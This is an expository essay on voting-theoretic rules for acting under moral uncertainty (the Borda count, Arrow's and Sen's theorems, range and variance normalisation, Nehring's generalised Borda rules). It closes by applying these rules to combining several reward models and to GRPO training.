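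Non-consequentialism ranks B above A with C between them, while the other two theories rank A immediately above B. By modified IIA and anonymity, the order of A and B therefore depends only on the credence in non-consequentialism. A and B tie when that credence is one third, so by positive responsiveness A ranks above B when it is lower. Jason's credence in non-consequentialism is 30%, so A ranks above B. By the same reasoning, C ranks above A because only virtue theory ranks A above C, and his credence in it is 30%. C also ranks above B because his credence in consequentialism, the only theory that ranks C above B, is 40%, which is more than one third. The resulting order is C, A, B, as in the Borda count.

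The general theorem assumes a continuum of voters, which is artificial for an electorate but natural for credence, since credence can take any value between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes that no voter ranks two options equally. Maskin reports a proof that the result still holds with ties when there are three options.

Ranking consistency looks like the least important of the conditions, since nearly every method in use satisfies it, but the theorem fails without it. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other rules for three options that satisfy all the remaining conditions, both for infinite electorates and for large finite ones. Maskin quotes an example of Gendler's. Let b₂ and b₁ be the shares of voters who rank x two places and one place above y, and let b₋₂ and b₋₁ be the shares who rank y above x by as much. The Borda rule puts x above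 y when

(2b₂ − b₋₁) + (b₁ − 2b₋₂) > 0,

while Gendler's rule multiplies each bracket by a factor that depends on the profile:

(6 + b₂ + b₋₁)(2b₂ − b₋₁) + (6 + b₁ + b₋₂)(b₁ − 2b₋₂) > 0.

The Borda count and Gendler's rule can disagree. Suppose 39% rank three options in the order A, C, B, another 41% rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 20% rank them B, C, A. B wins the Borda count by 122 to A's 119. Under Gendler's rule, the sum for A against B is 6.8 × 0.37 − 6.2 × 0.40, or about 0.04, so A ranks above B even though 61% rank B first.

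The formula has no obvious rationale and isn't a serious rival to the Borda rule, but it shows that modified IIA can't justify the Borda rule without some version of Young's consistency condition. Profiles made up only of Jason's three rankings are an exception. Gendler proves that for these profiles, if there are finitely many voters, the only rules that satisfy modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality are the Borda rule and trivial variants of it, such as declaring everything a tie.

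### Clones and the size of an option

A train is about to hit five people. Sophie can do nothing (A), flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person (B), or push a large man in front of it (C). MacAskill and colleagues give her these credences:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | B, C, A |
| Simple Kantianism | 30% | A, then B and C tied |
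| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30% | A, B, C |

The full Borda scores are 50 for B, 40 for A and −90 for C, so Sophie should flick the switch (B). Now suppose she can flick it to the left or to the right, with the same result. Each theory ranks the two versions equally, which makes them clones. A's score rises to 60, each version of B stays at 50, and C's falls to −160. Sophie should now do nothing (A), even though the only change is that B has been split into two equivalent options.

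The change occurs because A beats B by 20 points and gains those points twice when there are two versions of B. B beats C by 70 points, so C now loses 70 points twice. In general, cloning an option helps the options that beat it and hurts those it beats. This also matters for reward models, because Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons orders responses by their Borda scores when annotators compare every pair equally often.

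MacAskill and colleagues repair the rule by adding a measure, which assigns each option a share of the space of possibilities, with the shares adding up to 1. An option's score under a theory is then the total share of the options below it minus the total share of those above it. If A, B and C have one third each, the scores are a third of the original ones: 16⅔ for B, 13⅓ for A and −30 for C. When B splits in two, its versions divide its third between them and every score stays the same. The measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options, because the total shares above and below an option are always finite.

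The repaired rule still tells Sophie to flick the switch, although doing nothing is the Condorcet winner. It beats flicking the switch by 60 to 40 and pushing the man by 60 to 40. B comes out ahead only because it beats C by much more than A does. How much that counts depends on C's share. If a is A's share and c is C's:

- A's score is 20(1 − a), since it beats everything else by 20 points.
- B's score is 70c − 20a.
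- B's score is higher than A's exactly when c is greater than 2/7.

So whether Sophie should flick the switch depends on how large an option pushing the man is, even though she won't push him either way.

Tarsney argues that no way of setting such shares is natural, and that any method will make the rule depend on morally irrelevant facts about the situation. Sophie's case supports his argument. If she counts three options and gives each a third, c is one third, which is above 2/7, and she should flick the switch. If she first gives half to doing nothing and half to doing something, and then divides the second half equally, c is one quarter and she should do nothing. Both divisions seem reasonable. Once the shares are set, the measure protects the rule against splitting an option, but it doesn't determine what the shares should be.

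MacAskill and colleagues claim only that a decision-maker can form a rough idea of the options in front of her. That may be enough when every plausible set of shares gives the same result, which she can check by seeing whether all plausible values of c fall on the same side of the 2/7 threshold. If c could plausibly fall on either side, as it could for Sophie, a rough idea isn't enough.

### Order turned into quantity

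Tarsney also objects that the Borda rule treats theories that only rank options as if they also measured the differences between them. Kant's ranking of murder, lying and failing to aid doesn't include how much worse one is than another, but if these are the only three options, the Borda score changes by the same amount with each step in the ranking.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the scores are a way to reach a principled decision when the theories don't supply quantities, not a description of what the theories hold. This answers the charge that the rule misrepresents Kant, but it doesn't explain why a principled decision should use equal steps. Maskin's argument about utilities gives a reason only if the sizes exist and we don't know them. That condition plausibly holds for voters, and perhaps for a theory that nobody has worked out in detail, but not for a theory that has no sizes.

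A better answer starts from the pairwise form of the rule. In Jason's case, C beats A by 40 points, which is the difference between two credences, 70% and 30%. Credences are quantities, so we can add them up even if the theories only rank the options. Nehring makes this point in a general study of what he calls ordinal uncertainty, in which a single decision-maker is unsure which of several rankings to act on and has no information about how much better one option is than another. He names moral uncertainty as a possible application.

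This answer is incomplete because it adds C's margins against A and B with equal weight, and someone could count one comparison more than the other. Equal weights amount to equal steps between places, so the objection still applies, now to how much each comparison should count. Nehring doubts that ignorance justifies equal weights, and compares using them to assigning equal probabilities to outcomes one knows nothing about.

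His main example against them, put in terms of credence, gives 99% to a theory that ranks a first, b second and a hundred other options below them, and 1% to a theory that ranks b first, then the hundred others in the same order, and a last. The Borda totals are 9,999 for a and 10,001 for b. So b wins, despite 99% credence in a theory that ranks a first, because of a hundred options that both theories rank below b. Without those options, a would win by 99 to 1. A measure prevents this unless it gives the hundred options more than 98% of the space. But they may all be distinct acts, and someone who gives equal shares to distinct acts will get the same bad result.

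### Letting the theories set the weights

Nehring generalises the Borda rule. He rejects an option if some other option, or a random mixture of options, has a better pairwise margin than it does against every option. An option survives if it has the highest weighted sum of pairwise margins for at least one choice of weights. He calls rules that choose in this way generalised Borda rules. The rule with a measure is one of them, and it uses the measure as the weights. In Sophie's case, pushing the man is rejected because doing nothing has a better margin against all three options. Doing nothing and flicking the switch both survive, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

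*Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) proposes weighting each option by the share of inputs that rank it first. For Sophie, that gives doing nothing a weight of 60, flicking the switch 40 and pushing the man 0. The margin by which flicking the switch beats pushing the man no longer counts, so doing nothing wins. If the switch moves in two directions and the two versions share utilitarianism's 40%, the result stays the same. In the example with 102 options, the hundred bad ones never come first, so they have no weight and option *a* wins. Jason should still hire C, and Julia should still call for a retrial.

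This variant largely meets Tarsney's objection about the measure, because the weights come from the rankings and credences instead of a map of possible acts. It is less clear why first places should matter so much, since two options that every theory ranks first or second can have very different weights. Nehring doesn't claim that the rule is ideal.

For moral uncertainty it has a more specific fault, which is that its weights change when credences do. Suppose someone divides 100 parts of credence among three theories and then adds 10 parts to a fourth:

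| Ranking, best first | Parts before | Parts after |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, B, C | 36 | 36 |
| B, C, A, D | 34 | 34 |
| D, B, C, A | 30 | 30 |
| C, A, B, D | 0 | 10 |

Before the change, multiplying each margin by the opposing option's first-place parts gives A 248 points and B 48, while D and C have negative scores. Afterwards, B has 888 and A has 508. The winner changes from A to B, although the only theory that gained credence ranks A above B. That theory ranks C first, so comparisons with C now count, and B beats C easily while A loses to C.

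The plurality-weighted rule therefore violates Updating Consistency, and MacAskill and colleagues rejected Condorcet methods for violating the same condition. A fixed measure avoids this problem because its weights stay the same when credences change, but the decision-maker then has to justify the weights some other way.

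## Scores without a common unit

The Borda rule uses only the order of the options, so it wastes information when a theory also measures how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and colleagues show this with two theories whose scores share no unit. They give the theories equal credence, but a slight imbalance makes the example more useful:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
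| Theory 1 | 51% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 49% | 0 | 90 | 100 |

Both theories put B close to their best option and far above their worst. Yet the Borda totals are 102 for A, 100 for B and 98 for C, so the rule picks A, the worst option on theory 2. Using the sizes of the differences would be better, but a counterpart of Arrow's theorem for scores limits how a rule can do this.

### Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem

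Arrow thought that comparing one person's utility with another's was meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that judging what is best for a society requires more information than rankings contain. In 1970 he proved that measuring each input more finely isn't enough.

In Sen's setting, a rule may use the scores themselves. IIA then requires that the overall ranking of x and y depend only on the scores the inputs give x and y. Multiplying one input's scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them must not change the result. Given at least three options and the rest of Arrow's conditions, one input is still a dictator.

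The reason is that two scores on such a scale contain nothing but an order. Theory 1 scores A and B at 10 and 9. Suppose that in another profile it scores them at 500 and 2. Multiplying its original scores by 498 and subtracting 4,480 turns 10 into 500 and 9 into 2. In general, if an input scores x and y at u and v in one profile and at u′ and v′ in another, the required change is

a = (u′ − v′) / (u − v), b = u′ − au.

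The multiplier a is positive exactly when the input orders x and y the same way in both profiles. (If it ties them in both, adding a constant is enough.)

If every input orders x and y the same way in two profiles, we can rescale each input in the first profile so that its scores for x and y match those in the second. The rescaling can't change the result, and by IIA the rescaled profile must give the same order of x and y as the second. So the result for each pair depends only on how the inputs order that pair, and Arrow's original theorem applies.

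This argument wouldn't work with three scores, because a multiplier and a constant can match any two numbers but not any three. Rescaling theory 1 doesn't change the fact that its gap between B and C is nine times its gap between A and B. That ratio is the information an interval scale adds to a ranking, but under IIA a rule can't use C to decide between A and B. So a rule without a dictator must compare score differences across theories or give up IIA.

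### Adding up comparable differences

If the theories share a unit, one can maximise expected choiceworthiness. Writing pᵢ for the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(x) for its score for option x, the total for x is

V(x) = Σ pᵢWᵢ(x).

This needs comparable differences but not comparable levels. The rule meets the score versions of all five of Arrow's conditions:

- It gives a total for every option whatever the scores are.
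- The totals, being numbers, always form a complete and transitive ranking.
- If every theory scores x above y, x has the higher total.
- The order of x and y depends only on the scores of x and y.
- No theory is a dictator if at least two have some credence. A theory with 99% loses to one with 1% when the second sees a difference more than 99 times as large.

*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers whose systems allocate scarce resources such as power grid capacity, gives a more general result. Suppose a rule ranks at least three options for every possible set of scores and satisfies the Pareto condition, IIA and continuity, which keeps small errors in the scores from abruptly reversing a ranking. Then some continuous function of each option's own scores reproduces all the rule's rankings. The theorem doesn't determine the function's form.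 Without comparability, the function can depend on only one input, while comparable differences also allow weighted sums.

The winner then depends on the exchange rate between the theories' units. If the scores in the example were in a common unit, the totals would be 5.1 for A, 48.69 for B and 49 for C, so C would win. If theory 2's unit were worth half as much as theory 1's, B would win.

Even a natural exchange rate can have startling results. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which values the mean. Suppose one unit counts the same in both, and a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion while halving average happiness. The sum would rise by billions of units, while the average would fall by half its former level. Maximising expected choiceworthiness then favours the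 policy unless one is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view. Hedden thinks this is crazy, but MacAskill and colleagues report that Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept it. The example doesn't refute the rule, but it shows how much the rule's verdict depends on the common unit.

### Giving every theory the same range

Normalisation rescales each theory's scores by some feature of those scores, then takes the credence-weighted sum. This uses the sizes of differences between scores without requiring us to know how the theories really compare.

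The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed one version in 2000, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. It treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. The exception is a theory on which all the options are equally good, which has no effect on the choice. In the example, theory 2's scores become 0, 9 and 10. The totals are 5.1 for A, 9 for B and 4.9 for C, so B wins.

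Andrew Sepielli objects that the principle is arbitrary, because one could equally well fix the distance between the best option and the average one. Sen made the same complaint about a similar rule for people's utilities, which gives each person's worst alternative 0 and best alternative 1. He argued that this rule may look fair, but so does giving the worst alternative 0 and making the utilities of all the alternatives add up to 1.

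Lockhart defends his principle as fair competition, like counting ballots equally however strongly voters feel. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli that nobody can be unfair to a theory, so fairness is no guide to how theories actually compare. They still think "equal say" is a good aim when there is no fact about how theories compare, because any other choice of unit favors some theories over others. If one matches total and average utilitarianism in a world with a single inhabitant, the total view decides nearly every real question about population, whereas the average view does if one matches them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people.

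Requiring that theories have equal say rules out some of the alternatives. Suppose one theory scores four options 10, 10, 10 and 0, and its mirror image scores them 0, 0, 0 and 10. The best option is 2.5 above the average on the first theory and 7.5 above it on the second. Equalising that distance would triple the first theory's influence relative to the second, although they differ only in direction. Lockhart's principle treats the two alike, but it has trouble with theories that put nearly all options at one extreme or the other.

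Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying and 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges over all conceivable options, one lie on the absolutist theory counts as much as the whole utilitarian scale. She must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were one in 100 million.

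### The case for equal variance

MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting instead. It subtracts the mean of a theory's scores from each score, divides by their standard deviation, and adds the results across theories, weighted by credence. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, theory 1's scores become 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41, and theory 2's become −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82. The totals are −0.27 for A, 0.59 for B and −0.32 for C, so B wins again.

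One argument for variance is geometric. With two options, a theory that scores them at −4 and 1 is the point (−4, 1) on a graph, and theories that score both options equally lie on the diagonal. A theory on the diagonal has no influence on the choice, so a theory's distance from the diagonal is a natural measure of its say. With n options, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the mean score μ, and the squared distance to it is

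Σ (W(x) − μ)² = n × variance.

Giving all theories the same distance therefore means giving them the same variance. (The book describes the distance as equal to the standard deviation, but it is √n times as large, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The argument's weak point is its choice of ordinary straight-line distance. If the distance between two theories is instead the largest gap between their scores for any one option, then the distance from a theory to the nearest indifferent theory is half the theory's range, and the same argument supports Lockhart. So the geometry doesn't answer Sepielli's charge of arbitrariness, but it does narrow the charge to the choice of distance.

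The other argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. MacAskill and colleagues ask how much a theory gains, by its own standards, from a tiny rise in its credence when one has no idea how the rest of the credence will be divided. They count theories as having equal say when this gain is the same for each. They also require the gain to be measured on the same scale that is used to make the choice. Owen Cotton-Barratt proved that only variance normalisation meets both requirements.

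The proof is in an unpublished manuscript, but a rough argument explains the square. A tiny rise in a theory's credence changes the choice only when two options are almost tied overall. The larger the gap between the theory's scores for the two options, the more often the rise changes the choice, and the larger the gain on the theory's scale when it does. The expected gain is thus proportional to the square of the gap. For two options drawn at random, the average squared gap is twice the variance of the theory's scores.

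This rough argument assumes that any two options are equally likely to be in contention, but real choices often include options nobody would pick. Tarsney imagines ten equally credible theories and ten options, one of which every theory ranks last. Under five of the theories, the gap between the best option and this terrible one is about 10 times the gap between the best and the second-worst. Under the other five, it is about 10 billion times as large. The terrible option accounts for nearly all the variance in the second five theories, so they have almost no influence on the choice among the nine options worth considering. It seems wrong that a disagreement about how bad a hopeless option is should settle the choice among the good ones.

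Variance normalisation doesn't clearly solve the case of the woman with the murderer at her door, either. If absolutism forbids half of all conceivable options, a lie scores two standard deviations below a permitted option. At 1% credence in absolutism, that difference counts for 0.02, so lying comes out ahead only if saving her family is worth more than about 0.02 standard deviations on the utilitarian scale. For a family of four, the utilitarian standard deviation would have to be below about 200 lives. Nobody knows whether it is, because that depends on how utilitarian value varies across all conceivable options.

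### Available options or all conceivable ones

If C is no longer available in the two-theory example, both methods switch from B to A:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range, all three options | 5.1 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Equal range, without C | 5.1 | 4.9 | |
| Equal variance, all three options | −0.27 | 0.59 | −0.32 |
| Equal variance, without C | 0.02 | −0.02 | |

Narrow normalisation scales each theory's scores by their range over the available options. With C available, theory 1's one-point preference for A over B is a tenth of its range. Without C, it is the whole range, as is theory 2's 90-point preference for B over A. When only two options are available, each theory has a single gap between its scores, and normalisation makes these gaps equal, so the option backed by more credence wins. Because narrow normalisation uses only the available options, it violates contraction consistency.

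Broad normalisation fixes each theory's scale over all conceivable options. If A, B and C were the only conceivable options, theory 1's preference for A would still count for a tenth of its range after C dropped out, and B would still win. But both broad and narrow normalisation violate IIA. If theory 2 scored C at 1,000 instead of 100, its gap between A and B would shrink relative to its range and its standard deviation. Normalising by either would then put A ahead of B, although no theory had changed its score for A or B. Rescaling a theory doesn't affect a normalised rule, so by Sen's theorem, any such rule that ranks every profile, respects unanimity and has no dictator must violate IIA.

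MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow normalisation, for the same reasons they prefer the narrow Borda rule. Sepielli objects that narrow versions of Lockhart's principle can't reflect that a decision matters more on one theory than on another, and that they compare the same two options differently on different occasions. The reply is that when theories are incomparable, there are no facts about their relative stakes to get wrong, and the normalised scores are only a way to reach a decision.

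That reply doesn't deal with a sequence of choices that Tarsney devised against rules that ignore the sizes of differences. Someone gives equal credence to three theories and faces three choices. In each choice, one option is better by 1 point on two of the theories, and the other is better by 10 points on the third. The third theory is a different one each time. Narrow normalisation always picks the option favoured by two theories, which gives a total of 2 points on each theory. Always picking the other option would have given 10 points on each. If each theory's points add up across the three choices, narrow normalisation therefore gives a worse result on every theory, and this conclusion doesn't require comparing points between theories. Tarsney notes that statistical normalisation avoids the problem only by fixing its scale over more than one choice, such as all the choices a person faces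 in her lifetime.

A wider scale also creates problems, because some theories have no best or worst conceivable option. Total utilitarianism, for example, always regards adding another happy person as an improvement. Equal range can't handle such a theory. The theory may still have a variance if extreme options take up little enough of the space of possibilities, but Tarsney suspects that on the broad version some theories will inevitably lack one.

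Either way, variance depends on how one divides up the options. In an example from the book, four options score 18, 16, 6 and 0 under one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 under another, so both theories have a variance of 54. If someone splits the last option into two equivalent versions, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. Fixing this requires the same measure over options that the Borda rule requires, and it is just as hard to justify. Equalizing the theories' ranges avoids the splitting problem without such a measure.

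### Trolley problems for a learning agent

Ecoffet and Lehman tested several of these ideas on software agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the experiments, each moral theory supplied a reward, and the designer fixed the credences. The agents were very small neural networks moving around a grid, and each variant had only one training run, so the experiments are best read as illustrations.

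The grids were versions of the trolley problem. In the basic one, a trolley will hit X people, with X between 1 and 10, unless the agent stands on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian reward subtracts a point for each person harmed, while the deontological reward subtracts a point only if the agent causes the harm.

Adding up the rewards weighted by credence failed, as expected. When Ecoffet and Lehman changed the deontological penalty from 1 point to 10, which expresses the same theory in different units, the agent's behaviour changed markedly.

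They then tried Nash voting, which gives each theory the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions and scales the votes by credence. Each theory has a separate learner trained to get the most from its budget. With a single trolley, both learners spent everything on their theory's preferred action, so the agent followed the more credible theory whether X was 2 or 10. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row on one budget, the learners began to save votes for decisions that might matter more.

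Nash voting also failed to compromise. In another grid, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting is a sensible compromise when X is large and the credences are close, but under Nash voting the agent essentially never diverted. It sometimes diverted when each theory's learner had trained without knowing which opponent it faced. This suggests that part of the cause was tactical voting, which was possible because the competing learners, unlike the theories themselves, could misreport their preferences.

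Variance voting prevented tactical voting by basing each theory's votes on its actual scores, which were its expected total future reward from each action under the compromise policy. The agent then diverted the trolley when credences were similar, and it took account of X even with only two options, which narrow variance voting couldn't have done. Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations the agent might meet, with different values of X, so a trolley heading for ten people counted as a high-stakes case. This scope, between narrow and broad, is workable at least for a designer who can simulate those situations.

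Variance normalisation broke down when a doomsday button was added to the trolley problem. Pressing the button scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it was never the best option under either theory, but its presence made the agent much more likely to leave the trolley alone. In a simplified calculation that treats each trolley as a single choice, with ten people on the track, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 37% without the button, or about 78% with it. The threshold rises because most of utilitarianism's variance now comes from the button.

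Ecoffet and Lehman call this a violation of IIA, though adding an option strictly concerns contraction consistency. Removing options that every theory rejects would fix this example, but they see no obvious way to extend that fix to harder cases. The button did not affect Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the right algorithm may depend on the theories and the setting, which seems fair, since every method failed at something.

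### When theories differ in kind

The theories so far have all had the same kind of scores. A person may also have credence in one theory that measures how much acts differ in value, another that only ranks them, and a third that only sorts them into permissible and impermissible. Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity and thinks it goes much further than others have recognised. Some theories allow infinite values. Others score options on several dimensions, with the second mattering only when the first is tied, or leave some options incomparable. No single rule seems right for all of them. Tarsney examines three responses.

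Structural enrichment adds information to the sparser theories. MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively favour a version of it. They replace each ranking with Borda scores, scale those to the same variance as the scores of theories that measure differences, and take one weighted sum. They normalise theories that already share a unit as a group, to preserve the comparisons between them.

Tarsney objects that this invents information, and that nobody has a general method for theories with infinite or many-dimensional values. He gives an example with a million options and ten theories that only rank them. All ten agree on which hundred options are worth considering. Nine rank the bad options strictly, while the tenth is indifferent among them. The tenth theory's Borda scores then have a far smaller variance, so normalisation gives its ranking of the good options more weight than the others'.

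He overstates the effect when he says that this guarantees victory for the tenth theory's favourite even at 1% credence, because the other nine theories can still outvote it if they agree. But its standard deviation is about 58 times smaller than theirs, so at 1% credence each step in its ranking counts for as much as a step in a rival's ranking would at 58%. Even if the other nine have 11% credence each, it has about five times the influence of any one of them. It gains this influence by not distinguishing between options that don't matter.

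Structural depletion instead ignores everything except the structure that all the theories share. Suppose someone has 49% credence in a theory that values only pleasure, 49% in one that also values beauty, and 2% in a theory that only ranks options. The first two share a unit. The pleasure theory prefers option 2 by 1 point, the beauty theory prefers option 1 by 100, and the third theory prefers option 2. If only the rankings count, weighted by credence, option 2 wins by 51% to 49%. Yet the person is 98% sure that one of the first two theories is right, and under those theories option 2 is as likely to lose 100 points as to gain 1. Nobody treats uncertainty about facts this way, for example by drinking a cup of coffee because the chance that it contains poison is only 49%.

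Tarsney tentatively defends a response called multi-stage aggregation, which combines similar theories first. In his example, Carl's brakes have failed and his truck is about to kill five people. Stopping the truck requires destroying it, which would kill Carl, who is innocent, and ruin the art he is carrying.

| Theory | Credence | Destroy the truck | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure has value | 30% | −30 | −100 |
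| Pleasure and beauty have value | 30% | −230 | −100 |
| Killing innocent threats is permitted | 25% | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Killing innocent threats is forbidden | 15% | Impermissible | Permissible |

Under My Favourite Option, one should destroy the truck, because the theories that favour doing so have 55% of the credence. Tarsney's method first adds up the scores from the two theories that have them, which gives −78 for destroying the truck and −60 for doing nothing. Those theories' combined 60% of the credence is then added to the fourth theory's, and doing nothing wins by 75 to 25. The method accounts for the higher stakes on the beauty theory without requiring made-up numbers for the last two theories. But if the final stage uses only permissibility, it has the same faults as My Favourite Option whenever there is a good compromise that no theory ranks first.

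MacAskill and colleagues reject multi-stage methods because they violate Updating Consistency:

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 4/9 | 4/7 | Ranks A, B, C |
| Theory 2 | 2/9 | 0 | Scores them 20, 10, 0 |
| Theory 3 | 3/9 | 3/7 | Scores them 0, 10, 20 |

Theories 2 and 3 share a unit, and their combined ranking is C, B, A. Together they have 5/9 of the credence, so C wins at first. When credence in theory 2 falls to zero, theory 1 has a majority and A wins, even though theory 2 ranks A first.

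Tarsney replies that their own method does the same. Suppose theory 1 scores three options 1, 0 and minus a billion, and theory 2, which shares its unit, scores them 1, 0 and 0. Theory 3, which can't be compared with either, scores them 0, 1 and 0. The credences are 30%, 40% and 30%. The huge negative score makes the joint variance of the first two theories so large that they have almost no weight in the choice between options 1 and 2, so option 2 wins because theory 3 favors it. If credence in theory 1 then falls to zero and the others rise in proportion, theory 2 outweighs theory 3 and option 1 wins, even though the only theory that lost credence ranked option 1 first.

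The violation comes from normalising comparable theories as a group, since the group's variance changes with the credences. If no two theories are comparable, each has its own scale, which doesn't depend on credence, and variance voting satisfies Updating Consistency, as the Borda rule does. Tarsney's reply therefore weakens one argument for Borda over Condorcet methods, which is that Borda scores can be added in a single weighted sum while a Condorcet method needs several stages. It doesn't affect the original objection to Condorcet methods when every theory provides only a ranking.

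## Combining several reward models

Reward models for helpfulness, accuracy and safety can disagree as moral theories do, and their scores may be just as hard to compare. Suppose three reward models score three responses to one prompt:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Adding the scores puts w first, with 13 points against 11 for y and 10 for x. Ranking responses by their lowest score puts x first, with 3 against 1 for each of the others. Multiplying the scores also puts x first, with 36 against 25 for y and 20 for w. Ranking by median score puts y first, with 5 against 3 for x and 2 for w. The Borda rule also puts y first, because y wins four pairwise comparisons across the three rankings, x wins three and w wins two. Each response wins under at least one ordinary rule, so the outcome depends on which rule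 the developer chooses.

### Shifting and stretching the scores

A Bradley-Terry reward model has an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so Model 1 would fit its training data equally well with 5 added to all its scores here. Multiplying them by 0.1 would worsen the fit, but the data still don't determine how much a point from Model 1 should count relative to a point from Model 2. Unless the developer has other grounds for comparing the models, neither change should affect the winner.

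| Rule | Original scores | Add 5 to Model 1 | Multiply Model 1 by 0.1 | Add 5 to Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | w | w | y | w |
| Minimum | x | y | w | x |
| Median | y | y | y | w |
| Product | x | y | x | x |
| Borda | y | y | y | y |

Ranking by the sum gives the same result when a constant is added to one model's scores, but the result can change when that model's unit changes. Ranking by the minimum can change in both cases. For example, y's minimum is Model 1's score of 1, and adding 5 to all of Model 1's scores raises that minimum. The median is less robust than the Borda rule, since adding 5 to Model 3's scores raises w's median from 2 to 7.

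### What each rule needs

The rules fail in different columns because they rely on different information.

| Rule | Information it needs | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Comparable differences | None of Arrow's five |
| Minimum | Comparable levels | None of Arrow's five |
| Median or another quantile | Comparable levels | None of Arrow's five |
| Product | A meaningful zero, and ratios within each model | Unrestricted domain, since scores must be positive |
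| Borda | Order only | IIA |

The first three rules keep all of Arrow's conditions only by assuming information that rankings lack. Hall and colleagues describe which continuous rules satisfy the Pareto condition and IIA under each assumption. Only weighted sums do if differences in score are comparable across inputs. If score levels are comparable and the rule must treat all inputs alike, the only options are rules that use the score at a fixed rank, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the median.

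A further fairness requirement singles out the minimum. Under it, moving points from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, must never make things worse. This is appealing when the scores measure people's welfare, but a low accuracy score doesn't wrong anybody in the way neglecting a person does. The better argument for using the minimum with reward models is that a serious failure on one count should disqualify a response. That argument still requires score levels to be comparable across models, and it supports a pass mark for each model at least as well as it supports the minimum.

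Combining scores by multiplication requires each score to have a meaningful zero, but the units need not be comparable. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) studies this case, in which each input's scores can be rescaled by their own positive multiplier. If all scores are positive, the only continuous rankings that satisfy the Pareto condition order options by the product of their scores, each raised to a power that serves as its weight. If scores may also be negative, one input must be a dictator.

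Nebel (2023) gives a short proof in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*. Its main step is easy to follow with two models, where (a, b) denotes a response's two scores. If one score is positive and the other negative, multipliers can turn the response into any other with the same signs, so all responses with those signs must compare with (0, 0) in the same way. Suppose that all responses with one positive and one negative score rank below (0, 0), whichever model gives the positive score.

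1. The response (0, −1) ranks below (0, 0), because (1, −0.5) beats it on both models and is itself below (0, 0).
2. By continuity, (0, −1) also ranks below (−δ, 0) if δ is small enough. By the same reasoning, (−δ, 0) ranks below (0, −ε) if ε is small enough.
3. Multiplying the second model's scores by ε must leave the ranking intact. So (0, −ε) ranks below (−δ, 0), which contradicts step 2.

A positive score from one model must therefore outweigh any negative score from the other, however large. Nebel extends this to show that the same model determines the result of every comparison.

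When scores can be negative, the usual product of the reward models' scores avoids dictatorship only by violating the Pareto condition. For example, a response scoring −2, −3 and 5 has a product of 30, while one scoring −1, −1 and 6 is better on every model but has a product of 6. Multiplying Bradley-Terry rewards is hard to justify because they can be negative and have no meaningful zero.

One repair is to choose a benchmark, such as the model's response before training, and multiply each response's gains over it across the reward models. Hall and colleagues show that this works even for interval scales without comparability if one relaxes IIA to let the ranking depend on the benchmark. If the benchmark scores 0 on all three reward models in the example, x wins, and no shift or change of unit can alter that, because the benchmark's scores change too. But if the benchmark scores −5 on Model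 1, y wins. The method also requires every response under consideration to score above the benchmark on every reward model, which a developer can't take for granted.

### Ranking responses within a batch

The Borda rule needs none of this information, but adding near-copies of a response can change its result, which matters in training. Suppose the developer adds two near-copies of x that every model ranks just below x. Then x beats three responses on each model, for a total of nine, while y beats none on Model 1 and four on each of the others, for a total of eight. So x overtakes y, although two of the three models still rank y higher. A measure over options could limit the effect of copies, but someone would have to decide which responses count as copies.

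Near-copies are common because developers often sample several responses to a prompt from the same language model. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the developer scores this group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. If the rewards come from Borda scores, a response's advantage depends on which other responses the model produced.

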